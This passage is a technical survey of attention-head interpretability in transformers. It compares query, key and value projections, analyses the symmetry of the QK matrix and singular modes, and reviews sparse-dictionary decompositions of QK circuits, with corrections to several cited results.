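A change of basis within the head doesn't affect the query, key or value strength. If W_Q becomes A W_Q, the covariance of the keys becomes A⁻ᵀ C_K A⁻¹, and the factors of A cancel in the query strength. They cancel in the key strength in the same way. The value strength uses only the OV matrix, which stays the same under a change of basis.

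In the worked example, suppose that the stream's two coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the original version, C_K and M_Q are both the identity, so the query and key profiles are both (1, 1). After the change of basis, the query matrix reads the first feature with strength 10, but the keys have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along that direction, so the product is 1. For the second feature, the two numbers are 0.1 and 10, which also multiply to 1. The query profile therefore stays at (1, 1), and the key profile does too, for the same reason.

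In a model with rotary encoding, we have to rotate the keys and queries to their relative positions before computing C_K and M_Q. The result then depends on the typical distance between tokens, as it should, because the same feature can attract attention from nearby tokens and have no effect on distant ones.

These strengths have different units. Query and key strengths are changes in a score, while value strength is a length in the residual stream. It therefore makes more sense to compare the order of the features than the numbers themselves, and there are two simple ways to do this:

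- *Rank correlation* compares the order of all features. It is 1 if both projections rank the features identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.
- *Top-n overlap* is the share of features that appear among the n strongest for both projections. For unrelated rankings of N features, it averages n/N.

With a dictionary of 16,384 features, two unrelated lists of the top 100 would share 0.6 features on average. Both the overlap between top-100 lists and the rank correlation are worth computing, because thousands of weakly read features can dominate the correlation. Two projections could read the same features weakly and still share none of the features they read most strongly.

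A head with similar query and key profiles can still match different features with each other. For example, it might match feature 1 at the destination with feature 2 at the source, and feature 2 at the destination with feature 1 at the source. Its query and key profiles would be identical, since both projections read both features. Only the combined QK matrix shows which features the head matches with each other.

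### Weighting by the data

A read subspace can contain directions along which the residual stream hardly varies. A projection may read such a direction strongly without receiving much information from it. The query and key strengths depend partly on the data, through the keys and queries that the head computes, but they don't measure how much the stream varies along f. The value strength and the subspace overlap don't use data.

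Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, deal with this in an appendix. They wanted to know whether different heads read the same information through their values, and studied a language model with 67 million parameters, a stream of 768 dimensions and heads of 128. For each head they computed M = W_OVᵀ W_OV, which describes the directions the head reads and how strongly each affects its output. They compared two heads a and b by the cosine

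S = ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖)

where ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Because M depends only on the OV matrix, this cosine survives a change of basis.

To weight it by the data, they took the following steps:

1. Collect stream vectors from many texts and subtract their mean.
2. Find the main axes along which the vectors vary, and how much they vary along each (principal component analysis).
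3. Stretch each head's OV matrix along these axes in proportion to the variation, and compute M and the cosine from the result.

The paper's main method splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one parts, each of which responds to a single direction in its input. Bushnaq and colleagues can therefore also compare what the heads read on only the texts where a particular part of the key matrix matters.

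Bushnaq and colleagues derived a chance level of k/(d + k + 1) for the unweighted cosine, which is 128/897, or 0.143, for their model. A simulation with 1,000 pairs of random matrices gave the same figure. The chance level is lower than k/d, or 0.167, because a random matrix reads some of its 128 directions more strongly than others and so has fewer effective directions.

The derivation uses a single random matrix for each head, but an OV matrix is the product of two. A similar calculation for products of two random matrices gives about 0.125, so the baseline of 0.143 may be slightly too strict.

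The chance level of the weighted version has no simple formula, so they obtained it by simulation, applying the same stretching to random matrices. This step is essential because weighting can raise the cosine between unrelated projections. Suppose a stream has 768 dimensions, one of which has 100 times the variance of each of the others. For two random 64-dimensional projections, the expected cosine is about 0.08 without weighting and about 0.47 with it, because both now appear to read mainly the dimension that varies most.

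Bushnaq and colleagues compared heads with each other but didn't compare the three projections of a single head. Their method would extend to that case by using W_QK W_QKᵀ for the query side and W_QKᵀ W_QK for the key side. All three projections would have to be compared on the same sample of stream vectors, because otherwise a difference between positions could be mistaken for a difference between projections.

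### What makes projections look more alike than they are

A direction with high variance can dominate a weighted comparison, as in the made-up case. Simulated baselines correct for this as long as they use the same data and weighting.

Correlated features are harder to deal with. They can give two projections similar profiles even if the model uses a different feature in each, and they make large chance correlations more likely. Ten thousand features that fall into a hundred tight clusters provide only about a hundred independent comparisons, so unrelated projections will often have a sizeable rank correlation by chance. Computing the profiles of random projections with the same dictionary shows how large these chance correlations can get.

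If a ranking takes into account how often or how strongly each feature is active, frequent features, such as those for punctuation or common function words, can reach the top for every projection. It is safer to compute profiles with all features scaled to the same length and to look at frequency separately.

The size of the items on a list can have a similar effect. Bushnaq and colleagues list the parts of one layer's value matrix that align best with each head. The top five for the first two heads share four entries, which respond to punctuation and formatting or distinguish function words from content words. The ranking depends partly on each part's size, so large parts will tend to rank high for every head. A short list of top features may therefore reflect the layer more than a particular head.

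Grouped-query models add another artefact because several heads share the same key and value matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues treated the shared matrices in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct as if each head had its own copy, so heads in the same group have a key overlap of exactly 1. The architecture produces this overlap regardless of what the model learns.

### Published measurements

No one appears to have published figures for how much W_Q, W_K and W_V overlap, relative to chance, within the same head of a trained language model. The closest results compare projections across different heads.

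Yamagiwa and colleagues computed overlaps for every pairing of query, key, value and output matrices in GPT-2 small and compared their distributions with that of random subspaces. Query-key pairings differed clearly from random, while query-value and key-value pairings were much closer to it. This suggests that queries and keys are related to each other in a way that neither is to values, but the measure of difference doesn't show whether the overlap is higher or lower than chance, or how large it is within one head.

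Projections of the same type in different heads overlap more than chance. The average over the four types and all pairs of heads corresponds to an overlap of 0.12, against 0.083 by chance. *Flag Varieties* (2026) also reports that the query subspaces of different heads in pretrained transformers overlap markedly more than random subspaces, and offers a simplified model in which weight decay favours redundant heads.

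These results affect which baseline to use. An overlap of 0.12 between W_Q and W_K in one head of GPT-2 small would be over 20 standard deviations above the level for random subspaces, but no higher than the average for the same type of projection in two different heads. Trained projections may overlap just because they all read more from the parts of the stream that carry the most information. A fairer test would compare the overlap between a head's W_Q and its own W_K with the overlap between that W_Q and the W_K of other heads in the same layer. Yamagiwa and colleagues also recommend baselines built from the observed weights, since even the pairing closest to random in their data had a noticeably different spread from the theoretical distribution.

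Their results for induction heads hint at a difference between keys and values. They ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by overlap and checked whether the 15 pairs of induction heads ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores about 0.0015, the key subspaces scored 0.685, the query subspaces 0.199 and the value subspaces 0.009. The high score for keys makes sense if induction heads all read what previous-token heads have written. The gap between the key and value scores shows that keys and values read different subspaces in at least one head, since the scores would otherwise be equal. It doesn't show how much the two subspaces of any one head differ.

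Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) compared W_Q with W_K directly in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, but with a measure that depends on the internal basis. They trained 36 small models, with 4 to 8 layers and about 4 to 8 million parameters, to predict text one character at a time. In each model, W_Q and W_K started out independent, identical or non-zero in different columns. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two matrices and the models' final error on held-out text.

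| Starting weights | Similarity at the start | Similarity at the end | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.197 |
| Non-zero in different columns | 0 | 0.20 | 1.197 |
| Identical | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.191 |

Models that began with identical query and key matrices also began with a shared internal basis, and may have kept part of it. Their higher final similarity could reflect the features that the heads read, the leftover basis or both. The nearly equal losses don't settle this, because models can perform equally well with different heads. We therefore can't safely conclude that training makes queries and keys less similar in the last row and more similar in the other two.

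Gupta and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the queries and keys effectively occupy, using the participation ratio. For variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the main axes, it is

(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

which equals the number of axes if all variances are the same and approaches 1 if one axis dominates. Queries spread over more dimensions during training, while keys mostly contracted. The gap between them grew in all 54 combinations of layer, model depth and starting weights, after averaging over random seeds.

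The participation ratio also changes with the basis. In the worked example, a change of basis lowers it from 2 to about 1.0002 for both queries and keys, although the head stays the same. The regular growth of the gap therefore isn't evidence that queries read a wider range of features than keys. It still needs an explanation, which may be how training changes the two matrices.

Their interventions are more informative about function, because they changed the scores. Repeatedly shrinking the weaker directions of W_K during training made attention more concentrated, and holding the strengths of W_K's directions at their initial values made attention more diffuse. The trend in the participation ratio was less regular in larger models. In public checkpoints of GPT-2 small and the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the gap didn't grow steadily in every family, and where it grew early in training, it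 later shrank.

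## Symmetry of the combined query–key matrix

A change of basis inside a head alters W_Q and W_K but not their product, the QK matrix M. With x_i at the destination and x_j at the source, the score before division by √64 is x_iᵀ M x_j. Swapping their roles gives x_jᵀ M x_i. The two scores are equal for every pair of vectors only if M is symmetric, meaning that it equals its own transpose.

Every M splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part N:

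M = S + N, S = (M + Mᵀ)/2, N = (M − Mᵀ)/2

When the tokens swap roles, the contribution of S stays the same and the contribution of N changes sign. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) applies this split to single heads of models that process both images and text. It proposes editing one part at a time to find out which one causes the model to describe things that aren't in the image.

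*Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) illustrates the need for an antisymmetric part with "the bank approved the loan" and "the loan approved the bank". A purely symmetric M gives "bank" and "loan" the same score in both directions, so the score can't show which one approved the other. In a real model, the stream vectors could still carry that information, for example as features for position or grammatical role.

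### The symmetry and directionality scores

To measure how symmetric M is in trained models, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, defined a symmetry score:

s = 2 (‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖M‖²

They give its range as −1 to 1, but the formula doesn't have that range. Since ‖S‖² and ‖N‖² add up to ‖M‖², a symmetric matrix scores 2 and an antisymmetric one −2. The proof of the stated range relies on a bound that is too small by a factor of two. Dropping the 2 from the formula gives the intended range:

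s = (‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖M‖² = tr(M²) / ‖M‖²

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. All the scores that Saponati and colleagues list for trained models are below 1, so they could be on either scale. This doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it does affect what a single number means. A score of 0.51 means that the symmetric part accounts for 76% of ‖M‖² on the intended scale, but only 63% on the printed one.

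The chance level is close to zero. If W_Q and W_K are independent random matrices and the stream has d dimensions, the corrected score averages 1/d with a standard deviation of about √2/d. For GPT-2 small, the average is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.002.

The second score, for directionality, compares the rows of M with its columns. The length of column k shows how strongly coordinate k of the source vector can affect scores, and the length of row k shows the same for the destination vector. Let r̄ be the total length of all rows that are more than γ standard deviations longer than the average row, and c̄ the same for columns. The directionality score is

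(r̄ − c̄) / (r̄ + c̄)

Here the stated range of −1 to 1 is correct. The score is 1 if only rows are unusually long, −1 if only columns are, and 0 by convention if neither rows nor columns are.

Unlike the symmetry score, the directionality score depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning. Suppose M = u vᵀ, where u is spread evenly over all coordinates and v lies along the first one. M then has a single non-zero column, and its score is −1. Rotating the stream so that u and v swap directions changes the score to 1, although the model still computes the same thing. Trained models may still favour particular coordinates, because common training algorithms adjust each weight separately. But the score can't show whether queries and keys read different features.

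### Why training might make M symmetric

Saponati and colleagues expected the two scores to depend on how a model is trained. Encoder models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words, and their tokens attend in both directions. Decoder models such as GPT-2 learn to predict the next token, and their tokens attend only to themselves and earlier ones.

Increasing the score x_iᵀ M x_j most efficiently means adding a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to M. This is a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of x_j. Ignoring the softmax, a training step therefore changes M roughly by

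ΔM ∝ Σ β_ij x_i x_jᵀ

where the number β_ij reflects how attention from i to j affects the prediction error. In bidirectional training, tokens i and j can each help predict the other, so together they contribute

β_ij x_i x_jᵀ + β_ji x_j x_iᵀ

If β_ij and β_ji are about equal, this sum is nearly symmetric. In next-token training, the later token attends to the earlier one but not vice versa, so one of the two terms is missing. But the same two words can occur in either order across many texts, which might still make M slightly symmetric.

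The argument for encoders has some gaps. Training changes W_Q and W_K rather than M itself, and to first order the resulting change in M is

Σ β_ij (W_QᵀW_Q x_i x_jᵀ + x_i x_jᵀ W_KᵀW_K)

Even with equal β, a pair of tokens is only guaranteed to make a symmetric contribution if W_QᵀW_Q equals W_KᵀW_K.

Encoders also predict only some tokens, usually a random 15% to 30% that are hidden during training. A pair of tokens contributes both terms only if both tokens are hidden. Saponati and colleagues estimate about one such two-way contribution for every four one-way contributions. But in another proof, they assume that a hidden token contributes little as context for predicting others, which would make these pairs unimportant. The argument may still work on average over many texts, because each of two related words will sometimes be hidden while the other is visible.

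The proof that next-token training creates a few large columns is less convincing. It considers one source token with vector y that helps predict many others, which changes M by

(Σ β_i x_i) yᵀ

The proof assumes that y varies equally in all coordinates, while the vectors x_i vary more in some than in others. Under these assumptions, the rows of this update differ in expected length while the columns don't, which would favour unusually long rows. On average, the columns are longer than the rows for coordinates in which the x_i vary little. They must also be shorter than some other rows, because the squared lengths of all rows and those of all columns have the same total.

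The last step of the proof has a related problem. It starts from the claim that row lengths have the higher variance, then applies a lemma that higher variance produces more large values. As printed, this implies more large rows, the opposite of the theorem, so the evidence for large columns has to come from measurements.

### Scores of encoder and decoder models

Saponati and colleagues computed both scores for every layer of dozens of public models and reported the median across layers. A selection:

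| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | decoder | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | decoder | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The combined query–key matrix is more symmetric in encoders than in decoders, with little overlap between the groups. ModernBERT has the lowest encoder score, just below the highest decoder score, which is DistilGPT2's 0.19.

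Directionality separates encoders from decoders less well. Decoders mostly have more negative scores, but BERT-tiny, an encoder, has the most negative score. Llama 3 8B appears twice in the published list, once with −0.65 and once with 0.01, so some of these figures may be unreliable.

Public models differ in many ways besides the training objective, so Saponati and colleagues also trained 12-layer models with the same architecture on the same texts, either to fill in hidden tokens or to predict the next one. On all three datasets, the combined query–key matrices became more symmetric in the models that filled in hidden tokens. This is better evidence that the objective matters than the comparison of public models.

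The objective can't explain every difference, though. Llama 2 7B and 70B both predict the next token, but only the 70B model, which scores close to zero, has several query heads sharing a key matrix. The Llama 3 and Mistral models also score close to zero and share keys in the same way. Different query matrices can't all match one shared key matrix, so sharing keys may reduce symmetry whatever the objective. The score could also depend on how the calculation pairs the shared keys with the queries.

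For models with rotary encoding, M describes only the score of a token with itself. At other distances, a rotation comes between W_Qᵀ and W_K, and the product is generally not symmetric even if W_Q and W_K are identical.

### Starting with symmetric weights

If encoders become symmetric anyway, starting them that way might save training time. Saponati and colleagues tested this by initializing W_K equal to W_Q, then letting the two change independently. An online summary of *The underlying structures of self-attention* by Saponati also includes a run with 24 layers. The time saved is the share of training remaining when the symmetrically initialized model reached the final loss of the model without symmetric initialization.

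| Data | Layers | Final loss, usual start | Final loss, symmetric start | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 4 | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| Red Pajama | 4 | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| Jigsaw | 12 | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 12 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| Red Pajama | 12 | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |
| Red Pajama | 24 | 0.209 | 0.189 | 34% |

The symmetric start helped in six of the seven comparisons. The exception was the 12-layer model on Jigsaw, by far the smallest dataset, with 159,000 online comments.

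The models lost some of their symmetry during training but ended up more symmetric than models with the usual initialization. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small next-token models whose query and key matrices started out identical, but their measure depended on the internal basis. The symmetry score doesn't depend on that basis, so a leftover shared basis can't explain the result here. However, the heads may have kept part of their initial M simply because training didn't remove it.

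Setting W_K equal to W_Q gives M = W_QᵀW_Q. This makes M symmetric, but it also means that a vector's score with itself is never negative, and each head starts by matching features with themselves. The benefit could come from this matching rather than from symmetry in general.

### Layer scores and single heads

Saponati and colleagues compute the public models' scores for whole layers. They multiply a layer's full query and key matrices, which gives the sum of the M matrices of all its heads. The caption to some of their training curves mentions medians across heads, but the published lists give medians across layers.

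No head uses this sum, because each head applies its own softmax to its own scores. The sum can also be symmetric when none of the heads are. Let e₁ and e₂ be two perpendicular feature directions of length 1, and suppose that a layer has two heads with

M₁ = e₁e₂ᵀ, M₂ = e₂e₁ᵀ

In each head, the query reads one feature and the key reads the other. Each head's combined query–key matrix has a symmetry score of 0, but the sum of these matrices is symmetric and has a score of 1.

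Each layer of BERT-base has 12 heads, so tr(M²) has 12 terms that involve a single head and 132 that combine two different heads. BERT-base's score of 0.51 could therefore come mostly from relations between heads. A sum of symmetric matrices is symmetric, so a score near 0 means that at least one head in the layer is not symmetric, though others may be.

### Symmetry and feature overlap

Even for a single head, the symmetry score doesn't measure whether queries and keys read the same features. The table shows why with four small matrices, giving the corrected score and the overlap between the query and key read subspaces for each.

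| M | What the head matches | Subspace overlap | Symmetry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ | each feature with itself | 1 | 1 |
| e₁e₂ᵀ + e₂e₁ᵀ | each feature with the other | 1 | 1 |
| e₁e₂ᵀ − e₂e₁ᵀ | feature 1 at the destination with feature 2 at the source, while the reverse lowers the score | 1 | −1 |
| e₁e₂ᵀ | feature 1 at the destination with feature 2 at the source | 0 | 0 |

In the first three heads, the query and the key both read features 1 and 2, yet their symmetry scores are 1, 1 and −1. The sum of the first and third matrices also has a subspace overlap of 1, but its score is 0. In the fourth head, the query and the key have no feature in common, and the score is also 0, about what a random matrix gets on average. A score near zero therefore can't be used to infer the overlap.

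A score far from zero is more informative, because its size can't exceed the squared cosine of the smallest angle between the two read subspaces. If a head scores 0.8 or −0.8, its queries must read at least one direction within about 27 degrees of a direction its keys read, but the other directions could be unrelated.

Idealised versions of the heads described earlier fit this pattern. A duplicate-token head that matches each token's identity with itself has an M close to Σ f_A f_Aᵀ and a symmetry score near 1. An induction head matches each identity with its copied version, so its symmetry score is about 0 if the copies lie in separate directions.

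### Paired singular vectors

The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a more detailed picture, because it shows which directions the head matches with each other. It writes M as a sum of rank-one matrices:

M = Σ σ_n u_n v_nᵀ

The vectors u_n have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors v_n. The positive numbers σ_n, called singular values, measure the strength of each term. The score then becomes

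x_iᵀ M x_j = Σ σ_n (u_nᵀ x_i)(v_nᵀ x_j)

so each term, or mode, matches one direction at the destination with one direction at the source. A 64-dimensional head has at most 64 modes. Together, the u_n span the query's read subspace and the v_n span the key's, so the SVD also provides everything needed to compute the subspace overlap.

*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) applies this decomposition to individual heads of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The paper examines whether patches attend to similar patches, which would help group the parts of an object, or to different ones that provide context.

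They first looked at attention itself in 16 models from six families, using 2,001 images that each show a group of similar objects and one that stands out. In early layers of most models, patches attended mainly to the same kind of object. In later layers, they attended increasingly to other objects and the background.

The weights showed a similar trend. For each head, Pan and colleagues averaged the cosine between u_n and v_n over all modes, weighted by σ_n. The average was high in early layers and tended to fall in later ones, reaching about zero in the middle layers of some models. In several models it rose again towards the end. One of these was SimMIM, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. After further training on image classification, its average fell in later layers instead, as in most classification models.

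Pan and colleagues also found that many modes have a recognisable meaning. Some link related objects, some link parts of the same object, and others link the foreground and the background. The researchers identified these meanings by colouring each image according to how strongly its patches align with u_n and with v_n. Like labels for sparse features, these coloured images are only correlational evidence of what a mode represents.

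The falling cosine doesn't show that queries and keys read increasingly different subspaces. The sum of the σ_n u_nᵀv_n equals the trace of M, so the weighted average is

average cosine = tr(M) / Σ σ_n

This measure is 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the four matrices in the table. Unlike the symmetry score, it distinguishes matching a feature with itself from matching it with another feature. But it is 0 for both the second and fourth matrices, although the query and the key read the same two features in one and different features in the other.

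This also explains how two findings that seem to conflict could both be true. Saponati and colleagues found that later layers of their text encoders were more symmetric than early ones, while Pan and colleagues found lower cosines in the later layers of most image models. A head that matches each feature with the other, like the second matrix, has a symmetry score of 1 but an average cosine of 0. The studies also differed in their models, training tasks and treatment of heads.

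The SVD works the same way for language models. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post marked as a work in progress, uses it to study the QK matrices of attention heads. However, a single decomposition of M isn't enough when the model uses rotary encoding.

The singular vectors of a head also needn't line up with its features. If two singular values are equal, the SVD doesn't determine the individual vectors. For the first matrix in the table, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of e₁ and e₂ would do as well as e₁ and e₂ themselves. Features in superposition also aren't perpendicular, as singular vectors must be, and they far outnumber the 64 modes. One mode can therefore mix several features, and one feature can be spread over several modes.

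## Sparse-feature decompositions of queries and keys

Sparse dictionaries don't have the limits of singular vectors, so their features may be closer to what a head matches. But they have to be trained separately, and that training introduces its own errors and biases into the results.

### From one score to a sum over pairs

To write out the bias and error terms in the sum over feature pairs, let c be the decoder's bias, a constant vector, and e the part of the stream vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct:

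x_i = Σ_a z_a(i) f_a + c + e_i

Substituting this at both ends of the score, with M for the QK matrix and without the division by √64, gives

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b z_a(i) z_b(j) f_aᵀ M f_b

  + Σ_b z_b(j) cᵀ M f_b

  + Σ_a z_a(i) f_aᵀ M c

  + cᵀ M c

  + e_iᵀ M x_j + (x_i − e_i)ᵀ M e_j

In the first line, the number f_aᵀ M f_b depends only on the weights and the dictionary, so one can compute it once and reuse it for every text. The activations z_a(i) and z_b(j) determine how much that pair of features matters for tokens i and j.

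The second line pairs the constant with features at the source, so it makes some sources score higher whatever the destination contains. The third and fourth lines are the same for all sources, so the softmax cancels them, at least when the model has no rotary encoding and the dictionary was trained on the normalised stream. The last line contains everything the dictionary missed. If it is large, a list of feature pairs only partly explains the score.

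Because only differences between scores affect attention, explaining why the head prefers one source to another means subtracting their two sums.

The numbers f_aᵀ M f_b form a table with one row for each query feature and one column for each key feature. With 16,384 features on each side, one head's table has 268 million entries. The entries are far from independent, since they are all computed from the 64 numbers that each projection assigns to each feature. Very few are exactly zero, because two random vectors in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.125. Most of the table is therefore weak interference, and the practical problem is to find the few entries that matter.

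### One dictionary or two

The simplest design uses a single residual-stream dictionary for both tokens. The blog post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* does this for Google's Gemma 2, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12 to study the heads of layer 13. Liu and Deng also use one dictionary for both tokens. The table entry for a pair of features f_a and f_b is the dot product of W_Q f_a and W_K f_b, which, unlike the lengths Liu and Deng compare, doesn't depend on the head's internal basis. The entries are approximate because Liu and Deng normalise each feature direction separately, while the model normalises the whole stream vector.

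With one dictionary, feature 17 is the same direction for queries and keys, so one can easily count shared features by listing those that each projection reads most strongly and seeing how many appear on both lists. The diagonal of the table shows how strongly the head matches each feature with itself. Comparing the entries for (a, b) and (b, a) shows what would happen if the two features swapped places. This comparison separates a difference between projections from a difference between tokens.

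A residual-stream dictionary learns to reconstruct the whole stream, most of which may be irrelevant to a particular head. It can also miss a direction that varies little but strongly affects attention.

The alternative is to train one dictionary for queries and another for keys. Each can specialise, but feature 17 in one doesn't correspond to feature 17 in the other, so shared features have to be matched by direction. Two features with a cosine of 0.6 could be versions of the same feature or different but related features. One dictionary may also have a single feature for names while the other has separate features for first names and surnames. A useful baseline would be how well two query dictionaries match when trained from different random starting points, since even those might not match perfectly.

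Comparing what features read, when the dictionaries are trained directly on a head's query and key vectors, requires tracing the features back to the residual stream. A query feature and a key feature that point the same way inside the head produce a high score together, but they needn't represent the same thing. If a query feature's encoder responds to the direction w inside the head, it responds to W_Qᵀ w in the stream, and a key feature with direction w responds to W_Kᵀ w. These two stream directions can be completely different.

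### Dictionaries for single heads

A two-week project, *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on the query and key vectors of heads with known roles. The clearest results come from a two-layer model without MLPs.

In a previous-token head in the first layer, almost every query and key feature corresponds to one position in the text, so the two lists of features are nearly the same. The query feature for position 40 has its largest dot product with the key feature for position 39, and the same shift by one holds along the whole sequence. This shift distinguishes the head from one that attends to the current token or to the token ten places back, but it can be seen only by looking at which query features pair with which key features.

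In an induction head in the second layer, most of the interpretable query features mean "this token is X" and most of the interpretable key features mean "the previous token was X", where X is a common token or a group of related ones. This agrees with the account of induction heads from reverse engineering, although that account was not used to train the dictionaries.

One test gave the model the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", which should continue with "urs", the next piece of "Dursley". The model gave "urs" a probability of 0.89, or 0.88 with queries and keys rebuilt from the dictionaries. Removing the one key feature for "the previous token was D" lowered the probability to 0.008, while keeping only that feature, out of about a hundred active ones, gave 0.78. In sequences of random tokens, subtracting the same feature damaged induction for "D" much more than for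 other tokens.

The method worked less well on GPT-2 small. For an induction head there, the rebuilt attention to "urs" was 0.13, compared with 0.63 in the original. For the name-mover head 9.9, the strongest pair on the indirect-object prompt combined a query feature that fires after first names have appeared with a key feature that fires on first names. That pair explains why the head attends to names, but it was also the strongest pair for both occurrences of "John", so it can't explain the preference for "Mary". Two weaker query features looked positional, which would fit the position signal that Wang and colleagues found in these heads' queries.

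### Dictionaries trained to reproduce attention

An accurate reconstruction of a query may not accurately reproduce the query's effect on attention. Many source positions have such low scores that they receive almost no attention, so variation among those scores has little effect. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained their dictionaries to reproduce attention patterns instead of queries and keys. They applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small.

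They used two transcoders for each layer, with 2,400 features each. Both take the normalised residual stream as input. One outputs the queries of all 12 heads in the layer and the other outputs their keys. Training had two stages:

1. Compute attention from the rebuilt queries and keys, and train both transcoders to bring it close to the model's own attention, with a penalty for using many features at once.
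2. Combine the output directions of the two transcoders into a table of query-key pairs for each head. Multiply every entry by an adjustable mask that starts at 1, and train the mask to remove as many entries as possible while keeping the attention patterns accurate.

The first stage also had to reproduce attention when only the queries or only the keys were rebuilt. Otherwise, the transcoders could have learned queries and keys in a rotated internal basis, which would give the same attention when both were rebuilt.

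Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask because large entries in the table can be misleading. Two features may have a large entry but never occur together, or occur only in the wrong order. The model may even place features that never occur together close to each other to save space. The size of an entry also doesn't reflect how strongly the two features are usually active.

Only 14 to 20 features per transcoder were active on a typical token. The mask removed over 99.9% of about 69 million entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000. Replacing the model's attention with the reconstructed patterns reduced performance only slightly, though Wynroe and Sharkey note that removing the patterns altogether also does less damage than removing other parts of the model.

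The 99.9% figure overstates how selective the heads are, because between 80% and 95% of the features in both transcoders were dead, meaning that they never became active after training. The counts of live features imply that roughly 98% to 99% of the entries involve at least one dead feature, and removing those entries has no effect. Wynroe and Sharkey put the removable share among pairs of live features at 80% to 90%. This is the better measure of selectivity, and it still means that most query features are irrelevant to most key features.

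Some of the surviving pairs are recognisable. In layer 10, a query feature for months pairs with a key feature for numbers, which could help complete a date. A query feature for prompts to sign up or subscribe pairs with a key feature for earlier text in similar prompts, which may contain clues about what to subscribe to. A query feature active on a large share of tokens pairs with a key feature that fires only on the marker at the beginning of the text. This pair may switch heads off by sending their attention to a token from which they copy almost nothing. But Wynroe and Sharkey found many other features and pairs opaque, and warn that it is easy to read a false meaning into a pair.

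### Does the number of live features say anything about the head?

In all three layers, more key features than query features stayed alive.

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Key features per query feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1.7 |

Layer 2 has 524 key features and 144 query features, so if features match one to one, at least 380 key features have no counterpart among the query features. The number of shared features could be anywhere from 0 to 144. Comparing the two sets of directions would settle this, but Wynroe and Sharkey report no such comparison. The counts also describe whole layers, so they could come from a few heads.

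Some evidence suggests that the asymmetry reflects the model. The number of live features barely changed when Wynroe and Sharkey varied the dictionary size, the learning rate and other settings, which usually affect it considerably. However, they didn't use the standard technique for reviving dead features, and they think their transcoders could probably have been trained better.

The softmax could also produce more key features even if W_Q and W_K read the same directions. A source feature can change attention even if every query responds to it in the same way, but a destination feature has no effect if it changes the scores of all sources equally. Training on attention patterns would therefore retain some key features whose query counterparts are useless. This explanation is untested, but it means that the counts alone aren't enough to establish a difference between the two matrices.

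The single-head experiments gave the opposite result for induction heads. In the two-layer model's induction head, 1,050 query features and 215 key features were alive out of 8,192 on each side. But the penalty on active features was ten times as high for the keys, which by itself could account for the difference. In the previous-token head, where the penalties were equal, 250 query features and 256 key features were alive out of 256. Those dictionaries were nearly full, so they couldn't have shown much of an asymmetry. Live counts would be more informative if the two sides had equal penalties, spare capacity and equally accurate reconstructions.

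### Pairing built into the dictionary

Researchers at Anthropic tried to avoid the large table by pairing the features from the start. In a set of preliminary notes, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, call this approach QK diagonalization. It sends a head's queries and keys through separate encoders, and query feature n can interact only with key feature n. The score becomes a single sum,

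s_ij ≈ Σ_n g_n(q_i) h_n(k_j)

where g_n and h_n are the activations of the n-th feature on each side. Each n is then a matched pair by design, much like a singular mode, except that there can be more pairs than dimensions and only a few need to be active.

In almost every version, about a thousand features for various kinds of induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They included features for surnames, for directions such as north and left, and for syllables in words that begin with C or K. Adding more features didn't help. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to reproduce attention accurately with few active features, and suspected that pairs of single directions may be the wrong units. They moved on to features that compare several dimensions at once.

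A dictionary that pairs query and key features one to one also has to duplicate any feature that has more than one partner. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, for example, Wynroe and Sharkey found a key feature for names that goes with two query features, one for prepositions and conjunctions and one for titles that come before a name.

### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues used a residual-stream dictionary for both sides and worked on one prompt at a time. Their method, QK attribution, is part of a larger procedure for tracing how features influence each other:

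1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer.
2. Find the features in one layer that influence a chosen feature in the next layer, possibly at another token.
3. Divide that influence among the attention heads that carry it.
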